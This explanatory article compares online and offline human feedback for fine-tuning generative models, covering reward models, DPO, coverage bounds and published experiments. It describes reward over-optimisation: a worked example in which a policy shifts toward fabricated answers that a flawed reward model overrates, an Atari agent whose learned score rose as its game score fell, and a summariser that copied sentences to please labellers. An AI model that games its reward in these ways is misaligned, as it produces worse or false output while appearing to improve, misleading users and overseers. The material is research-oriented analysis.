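# Online and offline human feedback for fine-tuning generative models: how to get the most from costly labels

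## What human feedback is, and what online and offline mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for fine-tuning a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, with people's judgements of what it produces. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good output but most people can pick the better of two. Each judgement, or label, takes time and costs money, so developers have to choose whether to buy labels all at once before training or during training, on what the model is producing at that point. Researchers usually call the first approach "offline" and the second "online", though they do not all use the words the same way.

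### From a pretrained model to human comparisons

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any text fluently, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Developers usually train it to do so in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to sample prompts. In the second, people compare answers that the model has produced, and developers train it further on their choices.

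*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model made this way. About 40 contractors labelled the data, which included demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and comparisons for 33,000. The last stage of training used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because a second model scored the answers. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the pretrained model it was built on, 85% of the time.

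*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives two reasons to collect comparisons rather than more demonstrations. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone have no single correct answer to imitate. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbots. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer, and that choice is one label. Image generators collect labels in the same form. Midjourney, for example, shows its users several pictures for each prompt and can learn from which one they pick.

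### Turning choices into scores

A choice between two outputs does not give a number for how good either of them is. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, supplies one by assumption. Each output has a hidden score r, its reward, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

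If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, so we can't learn the absolute level of a reward from comparisons, only the differences between rewards.

The formula allows for disagreement between labellers. Two InstructGPT labellers who saw the same pair agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair had the same gap in reward and labellers chose independently, that rate would imply that the better output wins about 84% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 1.6. Real pairs vary, and some split labellers almost evenly.

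To estimate r, developers train a reward model. They take a language model, remove the final layer that produces words, and put in one that produces a single number. Then they adjust the whole network so that the choices people made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over all labelled pairs, where x is the prompt. When the reward model puts the chosen output 1 point ahead, the loss for that pair is 0.31. When it puts the chosen output 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31. Once trained, the reward model can score outputs that no person has looked at, for the price of the computation.

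### Two ways to train on the choices

Researchers call the model in training the policy, written π, and see it as a rule that gives each possible output y a probability π(y|x) for a prompt x. In the older route the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The aim is to

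maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the policy before this stage. The KL divergence, KL(π, π_ref), measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs. The constant β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. With β at 0.1, an output that has become 100 times as probable as it was under π_ref carries a penalty of 0.46, which its reward has to offset.

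The KL penalty is needed because the reward model is fitted to a limited set of labels. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it to keep the policy near the outputs on which the reward model's scores are valid. Without it, a policy easily over-optimises, meaning that its score keeps rising even though people no longer like its outputs any better. For the tasks on writing style, they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

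The other route does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective and used the fact that it has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π*, multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

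r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, and nobody can afford to compute it. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the policy directly:

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

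Suppose β is 0.1 and training has so far doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The quantity inside the sigmoid is then 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14. This gives a predicted probability of only 53% that the chosen answer is preferred, so the loss keeps widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities.

DPO in this form needs only a dataset of comparisons. The policy generates no text during training, which makes the method cheaper and much simpler to run. But Lambert, in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes versions of DPO that sample new answers from the current policy and obtain preferences on them during training. The choice of loss therefore does not determine where the labels come from.

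### Three set-ups behind two words

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline from online RLHF by when labels are collected. Offline RLHF has only a preference dataset from before training, while online RLHF can collect more labels during training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, instead call a method online if it trains on fresh outputs of the current policy. In their experiments, those outputs are judged by a preference model trained on the same fixed dataset that the offline method uses, so the online method receives no new human labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, call almost the same arrangement offline. Their offline baseline gathers every label on outputs of the starting model, fits a reward model to those labels,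 and then trains the policy on its own fresh outputs.

Tang and colleagues measured what fresh outputs add when the labels stay fixed, while Asghari and colleagues measured what fresh labels add when both sides of the comparison already use fresh outputs. Comparing the headline results of these two Google DeepMind papers without accounting for this difference would be misleading.

Offline feedback means labels that people give once, before training, on a fixed set of outputs. Online feedback means new labels that people give during training on outputs of the current policy. Online sampling means training on fresh outputs of the current policy, whether or not a person labels them.

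| Set-up | Outputs that train the policy | Who judges them | When people label | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline feedback, used directly | Those in the dataset | People | Once, before training | "Offline" in Tang and colleagues |
| Offline feedback with online sampling | Fresh ones from the current policy | A reward model that learned from the fixed labels | Once, before training | "Online" in Tang and colleagues, "offline" in Asghari and colleagues |
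| Online feedback | Fresh ones from the current policy | People for a sample, a reward model for the rest | Throughout training | "Online" in Ziegler and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues |

InstructGPT belongs mostly in the middle row because most of its comparisons came from the supervised model and only some from later policies. Ziegler and colleagues ran the clearest early example of online feedback. While the policy trained, they kept sending its latest outputs to labellers, retrained the reward model 19 times after the first fit, and paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. They did this to keep the reward model accurate on the kind of text the policy was now writing. Labellers still saw only a small share of the policy's outputs. The policy trained on two million outputs, and the largest runs used 60,000 human choices, about one for every 33 outputs.

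### Periodic collection

Periodic collection falls between collecting all the labels at once and collecting them continuously. People label a batch, developers retrain, and the new policy generates the outputs for the next batch. Asghari and colleagues used rounds of 25,600 choices, or about eight rounds for 200,000 choices. After each round, they went back to the original reward model and policy and trained both on all the choices so far. Their online method made a small update to both models after every 64 choices. With shorter rounds, the labeled outputs come from a policy closer to the current one, but if training restarts from the original models each time, more rounds require more computing. Ziegler and colleagues fit their reward model 20 times, which suggests that the difference between periodic and online feedback is a matter of degree.

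Commercial labelling tends to be periodic, whether or not anyone planned it that way. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as costing around $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. Meta collected feedback for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Lambert warns that "on-policy" is another loosely used term. In reinforcement learning, it describes data from the latest version of the policy, but people who buy preference data use it for outputs from the current family of models.

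### Labels as the scarce input

Besides paying for labels, buyers have to book labellers for mathematics or coding weeks ahead, according to Lambert, and should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. A choice between two outputs also carries at most one bit of information, while the policy can generate as many outputs as the computing budget allows. This imbalance is why *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) criticises offline RLHF for using expensive feedback without being able to adapt which comparisons people label.

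Researchers who want to compare methods by their appetite for labels use label efficiency, a ratio of label counts at equal quality:

label efficiency = labels the baseline needs to reach a given quality / labels the new method needs to reach it

Asghari and colleagues found that their best online method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate their offline baseline reached with 200,000, a label efficiency of more than 10. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a policy's output beats that of a fixed opponent, here the model before RLHF.

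A large gain in label efficiency can correspond to a modest difference in quality. Asghari and colleagues describe the relation between win rate w and number of labels n with the curve w = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted to the data. If b were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times as many labels would raise a win rate of 70% to about 76%. A method that reached 76% with the original number of labels would therefore be about ten times as label-efficient, though its win rate would be only six points higher. A buyer should ask for both the efficiency ratio and the difference in win rate at the quality level they need, because the ratio can change along the curve.

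What counts as a label also matters. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into the training data as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

### Simulated labellers

In many experiments on this subject, a simulated labeller, which is another model, provides the labels instead of people. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both outputs, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into a probability that one is preferred over the other, and draws a choice at random accordingly. Tang and colleagues relabelled their datasets with an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model. In both cases, the same simulator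 was also used to judge which policy won in the end.

Every method faces the same simulated labeller, which can answer hundreds of thousands of questions without changing its standards. The experimenter also knows the true preference, and so can detect over-optimisation as soon as it begins. Ranking methods under such controlled conditions would probably be too expensive with human labellers.

A simulator cannot establish how many labels a method would need from people. Asghari and colleagues argue that their simulator is much larger than the policies in training and makes correspondingly complex choices, which should help the results carry over. This is reasonable with respect to complexity, but the simulator's noise follows exactly the formula that the reward model assumes, and human disagreement need not. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired labellers on the best of four summaries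 only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A simulator can also be consistently biased. As a rule of thumb, according to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. A policy that learns to match a biased simulator's preferences will score well when the same simulator grades it.

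Ziegler and colleagues tried both simulated and human labellers on the task of continuing a text with positive sentiment. With an error-free simulated labeller, they needed 20,000 to 60,000 answers to do nearly as well as training on the true reward. With people, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a policy whose text people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time, and 20,000 did no better. The comparison is rough because the simulated runs used a smaller model and a stricter target, but it is still a reason not to base a labelling budget on the label count from a simulation.

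## Why labels on current outputs can teach more than labels on old ones

With offline feedback, the reward model usually learns only from the starting policy's outputs. Training the policy then makes high-scoring outputs more common, including some that were rare in the labelled data, so the reward model ends up scoring many outputs of a kind it learned little about. This mismatch between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift. In RLHF, the reward model's own scores guide the shift. If it overrates some rare kind of output, training makes that kind common, and new labels on current outputs then cover the overrated ones.

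### A worked example

Suppose a model gives plain answers, detailed answers, and fabricated answers that look detailed. The reward model has learned that people like detail. Its training data included very few fabricated answers, and it scores them even higher than answers with real detail.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
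| Detailed | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Fabricated | 0.01 | −2 | 1.5 |

With β at 0.5, the factor exp(score / β) in the best policy's formula is 1, 7.4 and 20.1 for the three kinds of answer. Multiplying these factors by the starting probabilities gives 0.70, 2.14 and 0.20, which add up to 3.04, so fabrications now make up 0.20 / 3.04 = 6.6% of answers. A smaller β would shift more probability to the highest-scoring answers.

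| β | Detailed answers | Fabricated answers | Reward model's mean score | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 51% | 2.9% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 6.6% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 19.6% | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 83.7% | 1.42 | −1.51 |

The reward model's score rises in every row, but true reward peaks at about 0.58, when β is near 0.45, and then falls. This is over-optimisation, which a developer who watched only the score would mistake for steady progress.

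Suppose the developer stops at β = 0.25 and buys 1,000 new comparisons. About 390 of the 2,000 outputs compared are fabrications, against 20 in 2,000 outputs from the starting policy. The most useful comparisons set a detailed answer against a fabricated one. The new batch has about 300 of these, while a batch of the same size from the starting policy would have about 6. The reward model predicts that people will choose the fabrication in 62% of these comparisons, but under the true rewards they would choose it in only 5%, so even a few dozen labels would expose the mistake. Once the reward model scores fabrications at −2, training again from the starting policy with the same β gives detailed answers 96% of the time and a true mean reward of about 0.96.

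The error is easier to catch in advance in this example than usual. With only three kinds of answer, 20 labelled fabrications might be enough to correct the score. A real reward model is a network that generalises from one output to another, so a handful of labels may not outweigh a broad preference for detail. A real policy can also go wrong in many rare ways. A dataset of affordable size will miss most of them, and training will lead the policy to the ones that the reward model overrates.

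### Over-optimisation in experiments

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early case from Atari games. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the reward model's score for the agent rose while the agent's actual game score plummeted.

To measure the effect in language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model as the simulated labeller. The researchers trained a second reward model on its labels and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. The curve they fitted for reinforcement learning has the form

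R = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. At small distances the bracket is large and the gold score climbs. As d grows the bracket shrinks, and eventually the score falls. Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher score from the learned reward model at a given distance, with no measurable improvement in the gold score at that distance. The penalty therefore seems to have helped only by keeping the policy from going too far, which stopping early would also do.

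The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve describes DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

More labels let the policy move further before this happens, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

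gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible outputs, and p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise the ceiling. If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support a KL of about 5.3 and 100,000 support about 7.6, so ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only 20%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, curves of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

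The proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs to label without any information about their rewards. This assumption is reasonable for offline feedback, but not for labels on a partly trained policy's outputs, because earlier labels have already influenced which outputs appear. The slow logarithmic return therefore applies to old labels, and the theorem does not establish how much better labels on current outputs can do.

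*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this fix, using a gold model to simulate the labeller. Over-optimisation shrank with each round of collection and retraining, as in the three-answer example, but it never disappeared. Improvements began to level off after three rounds.

### Measuring coverage

Theorists describe how well a dataset suits a policy with a coverage ratio. If μ(y|x) is the probability with which an output entered the labelled data, the ratio for a policy π is

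C = the largest value of π(y|x) / μ(y|x) over all prompts x and outputs y

A ratio of 1 means the policy produces an output exactly as often as it appears in the data. In the example, fabrications make up 1% of the data and 19.6% of the outputs from the policy trained with β = 0.25, so C is 19.6.

A reward model's average squared error on the current policy's outputs is at most C times its average squared error on the labelled outputs. In the example, the error grows by the full factor of C. The reward model is wrong only about fabrications, by 3.5 points, so its average squared error is 0.01 × 12.25 = 0.12 on the old outputs and 0.196 × 12.25 = 2.40 on the current ones. A developer who tested the reward model on held-out labels from the original batch would measure only the 0.12.

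Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this into a bound on the quality of the final policy:

shortfall from the best policy ≤ constant · C · √ε

where ε is the average squared reward error on the labelled distribution. In many standard settings ε falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels. The bound then falls in proportion to C/√n, so keeping it fixed when C doubles takes four times as many labels. The square appears because each comparison involves two outputs, and the data may cover both of them badly. In the example, a comparison between a detailed and a fabricated answer is 52 times as common among the current policy's outputs as among the starting policy's. Ten such comparisons would take about 33 fresh labels or 1,700 old ones.

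These bounds give the number of labels that would be enough in the worst case, so an actual run may need far fewer. The rate also depends on the analysis. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), which defines coverage over pairs of outputs, proves that doubling the number of offline labels is enough when the permitted shortfall halves, whereas Song and colleagues' bound would require four times as many.

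Fresh labels improve coverage because they change μ. In the example, the best policy at β = 0.25 gives detailed answers 96% of the time. Its coverage ratio is 0.96 / 0.29 = 3.3 relative to the starting policy's outputs, but only 1.24 relative to the flawed policy's outputs, even though a fifth of those are fabrications. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for rewards that are linear in known features. The first round of labels is enough to produce a policy with good coverage, and labels on that policy's outputs then make the reward estimate accurate on the kinds of outputs the best policy produces. The proof also uses a sampling policy that the developer designs before training, so it supports combining fresh outputs with well-chosen old ones.

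### What DPO and online sampling each require

Song and colleagues also proved that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the ratio of a policy's output probabilities to those of the data's source is bounded for every possible policy. Online sampling, which in their analysis uses no new labels, needs this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy.

The difference comes from which outputs each method has data on. DPO's loss depends on how far training has moved the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If training cuts the probability of both by 10%, the loss stays the same. The lost probability has to go to other outputs, and if the dataset doesn't contain them, the loss doesn't control which ones gain. Song and colleagues constructed a case with three possible outputs where the starting policy produces only two. A DPO policy can match the rewards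 of those two almost perfectly and still put some probability on the third. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is then infinite, and so is its shortfall. A real language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, so the practical equivalent is a very large ratio of the new probability to the starting one.

With online sampling, the KL penalty applies to the stray outputs the policy generates during training. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the final policy's KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed 2R/β, where β is the penalty's weight, so the data need to cover only policies within that limit.

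In the example, a policy that only fabricated would have a ratio of 1 / 0.01 = 100, so DPO's guarantee uses C = 100. The policy trained with β = 0.25 has a KL divergence of 1.23 from the start, and the highest ratio among policies no further away is about 41. By the squared rule, DPO would need about six times as many labels for the same guarantee. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee a KL as low as 1.23. With scores up to 1.5 and β at 0.25, it only limits the KL to 12, and the policy that only fabricates has a KL of 4.6. The theorem therefore excludes no policy in this example, and the advantage depends on the policy staying close to the start in practice.

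To test whether the missing control over KL matters, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty, computed on fresh, unlabelled outputs, to DPO's loss on the fixed comparisons. They called the method hybrid preference optimisation, or HyPO. On summaries of Reddit posts judged by GPT-4, it raised the win rate from DPO's 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger one. Fresh outputs therefore helped even though no person or reward model scored them. HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO on the same task, so control over KL accounts for only part of the advantage of online sampling.

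### The objection that fresh outputs add no information

New human labels add information about what people prefer, but it is harder to see how online sampling can help without them. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the fixed dataset, so its scores on fresh outputs can only repeat or distort that information. By the data processing inequality, no computation on a dataset can increase the information it contains about its source. DPO learns directly from the same labels, so it should do at least as well as online training with the reward model.

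Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, made the objection precise. Suppose that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, and that training finds the true optimum in both cases. Then RLHF and DPO return the same policy, whatever the coverage of the data. But Tang and colleagues had already found online sampling ahead in practice, and Swamy and colleagues found the same after removing every other difference they could. They used the same comparisons, the same starting model and DPO's loss throughout. For the online runs they drew 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model that had learned from the original comparisons, and used the best and the worst as a new pair. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

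| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the fixed comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes over the same data | 52.2% | not given |
| Online sampling, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online sampling, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the smaller model, online sampling from the supervised start beat DPO by 6.4 points with the same number of training steps and no additional labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) provides related evidence. During PPO, it kept adapting a reward model, trained on old preferences, to the policy's latest outputs, and the policy learned faster and reached a higher true reward.

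The objection is right that these methods create no new information about preferences, but wrong that DPO extracts everything the labels contain. Many policies can fit the same finite dataset, and the training method affects which one the model learns.

### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good judge is often simpler than a good generator. In their example of a maze, checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a given set of labels will yield a better reward model than policy. Reinforcement learning then derives a policy from the reward model, using computation but no more labels. In effect, RLHF searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward,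 while DPO searches all policies.

They tested this on two tasks where judging should be no easier than generating. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online sampling raised the DPO model's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. A reward model could judge well only if it could predict the reference summary, and a model that could do that could also write it. Online sampling changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

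Both results fit the explanation, but the ROUGE-L result also has a simpler one. Without access to the reference summaries, the reward model may have been inaccurate, and inaccurate scores don't help a policy, however complex the task. A test of model size gives stronger support, because it suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them. When used to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of equal size, and a larger one did no better.

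The explanation also predicts that the gap between the methods will vanish with unlimited labels. Swamy and colleagues trained on progressively smaller fractions of their dataset and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They infer that closing the gap on summarisation would take far more labels than they had. This result is consistent with the prediction but doesn't confirm it.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of this account by showing that a policy can learn to judge answers without learning to generate them. Any policy trained with DPO can also serve as a judge, with the change in an output's log-probability acting as its reward. Such judges usually rank answers less accurately than a separate reward model does, and one proposed reason is that they must also learn to generate good answers. Razin and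 colleagues trained both types on routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, a problem where generating a valid answer is believed to be much harder than checking one. The DPO-style judge identified valid routes in new networks with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for the separate reward model, but could not produce a single valid route itself.

They found a different weakness in DPO-style judges, which depend heavily on exact wording. In one experiment they trained a DPO-style judge and a separate reward model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, and both learned the training examples perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the reward model remained perfect, but the DPO-style judge was right only about 2% of the time, because raising the probability of particular words had lowered the probability of other words with the same meaning. The advantage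 of separate reward models largely disappeared when the subject changed, for instance from general chat to mathematics or code.

The two papers agree that a separate reward model often makes better use of the same labels, but they give different explanations, which lead to different predictions about where online sampling will help. If the cause is the difficulty of generating, online sampling should help more as tasks get longer and harder, as Swamy and colleagues expect. If the cause is sensitivity to wording, it should help most when the policy's new outputs express familiar content in unfamiliar words.

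### When a reward model needs fewer labels

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give a mathematical case in which the reward model has the advantage. They describe each output by d features, of which only k affect people's preferences. With n labels, the squared error of the learned reward is of the order of

k · log d / n for a reward model, and d / n for DPO

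If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, k · log d is 69, so the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO loses this benefit because a language model generates one token at a time. The best first token depends on everything that might follow it, and therefore on the starting model as well as the reward. As a result, DPO has to learn a target that depends on nearly all the features, even though the reward depends on only a few.

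The proof covers only a constructed task with two-token outputs, and its best rate assumes a fitting method that searches over possible sets of relevant features, which quickly becomes impractical. For a practical method, the guarantee is √(k · log d / n), which is better than d / n only when n is below about d² / (k · log d), or 14,500 in this example. But the proof that DPO can do no better than d / n applies only when n is of the order of d² or more, here about a million. The theory therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the practical method. However, in a small experiment with GPT-2 Large and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, Shi and colleagues found that the separate reward model gained an advantage over DPO as labels became scarcer.

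### Limits that more old labels cannot remove

The reward model's errors so far have come from having too few labels in the right places, but a reward model can also be too simple to be accurate everywhere. It then fits best on the kinds of answers that were labeled. Suppose it can judge answers only by length, and the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better. However many of those answers people label, the model will learn to prefer longer ones. After training, the policy's answers are all long and the longest are padded, so this preference is now wrong, and only labels on the new answers can reverse it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that RLHF with a reward model that is too simple may miss the best policy even with unlimited data from the old distribution.

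Shi and colleagues reached a compatible result by assuming unlimited labels and varying what each model can represent. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does as well as RLHF or better. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does better, and collecting fresh preferences for DPO may not close the gap. If both are limited in the same way, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and a version of DPO that collects preferences on the current policy's outputs can outperform both.

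Labels on current outputs teach less when those outputs become too similar. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that errors become difficult to correct with feedback once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives. If the developer in the worked example had trained with β = 0.05 before asking for new labels, 99.9% of the answers would be fabrications. Fewer than 3 in 1,000 comparisons would then pair a fabrication with another kind of answer, which is fewer than if both outputs came from the starting policy. Some methods keep outputs diverse by giving the policy a bonus for unusual ones. A simpler remedy is to draw one output of each pair from the starting policy, which would pair a fabrication with a plain or detailed answer in about 99% of comparisons.

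## Deciding whether a fixed dataset is enough

Labelling during training is harder to run than collecting one dataset beforehand, and it isn't clear from the theory when the extra effort is worthwhile. Experiments help, but most of them tested online sampling with a model as the judge, so they are weaker evidence on whether to keep paying people to label during training.

### Early results on games and simulated robots

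In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks without showing them the score. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers collected these choices throughout training, using 700 per robotics task and 5,500 per game. Each choice took three to five seconds, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The agents did nearly as well on the robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward, but results on the games were mixed. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from another 900 choices, although no reward function existed for that task.

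The experiments changed one part of the method at a time to test which parts mattered. In these runs, a program that had access to the true reward replaced the human labellers.

| Change to the method | Result |
|---|---|
| Collect all labels at the start of training | Poor performance and some bizarre behaviour |
| Pick pairs of clips at random, not by how much several reward models disagree about them | Better than picking by disagreement on some tasks |
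| Train one reward model instead of several, and pick pairs at random | Plotted without comment |
| Remove a penalty on large weights in the reward model | Plotted without comment |
| Show single frames instead of clips (robotics only) | Many more comparisons needed for the same performance |
| Give the reward model each clip's true score instead of comparisons | Much worse in robotics, mixed in games |

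When people gave all the labels at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part.

This is close to a worst case for offline feedback because the agents began by acting randomly, so the first clips contained very little good play to label. A pretrained language model, by contrast, already writes fluent text, and a dataset of its outputs will usually include some good answers.

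The result on picking pairs was also surprising, because the full method picked them by disagreement. Christiano and colleagues called this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation and suggested estimating how useful each label would be instead.

### A comparison with new human labels

Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline feedback, using human labellers for both. In the style tasks, the policy continued a book passage by 24 tokens, and labellers chose the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation. With 5,000 labels each, the two approaches did about equally well, with labellers preferring the online policy's text in 50% of the sentiment comparisons and 52% of the descriptive ones.

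For summarization, by contrast, labellers preferred the online policy to the offline one when each was trained on 60,000 labels. They chose its summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results. For news articles, the figure was 65%. The offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries.

One reason to treat the gap with caution is that training runs vary a lot, and repeating them with human labellers is expensive. In 60% of comparisons on the Reddit posts, labellers preferred a policy trained on 30,000 online labels to one trained on 60,000. If chance can produce a result like that, it could also account for much of a 64% preference.

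The labellers also seem to have rewarded copying. The online policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy. They failed to catch this during training, partly because online collection had made quality control harder. So the online labels may have made the policy better at satisfying these labellers without making it much better at summarising.

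They attribute the tie on style to how little data such tasks need, since a pretrained model can learn to recognise sentiment from a few examples. They let the KL divergence reach 10 on the sentiment task, which means a typical output had become about 22,000 times as probable as before, so the tie was not due to the policy staying close to its starting point. A reward model that recognises cheerful text wherever it occurs can stay accurate even when the policy moves that far.

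### The same labels with fresh outputs

Tang and colleagues compared offline training with online sampling without collecting new human labels for either version. A preference model judged the fresh outputs instead. They trained policies with 770 million parameters on four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Both versions used IPO, a loss related to DPO that pushes the gap between the chosen and rejected answers towards a fixed target.

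The researchers plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the supervised model. Both curves rose and then fell, as expected with over-optimisation. The online curve had the higher peak on all four datasets and was generally higher at equal KL, with a clearer lead on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. Tuning favoured the offline version, because the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for the online version.

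They then tested five explanations for the gap.

| Explanation | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of outputs | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on the result | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The answers in the dataset are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Rejected: the new policy was only slightly better than the supervised model |
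| A separate preference model judges better than the offline policy does | Compare their accuracy, then compare each policy's accuracy with its win rate | Half right: the preference model was more accurate, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its win rate |
| The fault lies in losses that set one answer against another | Train only to imitate the better answer in each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
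| Larger policies will close the gap | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but did not close |

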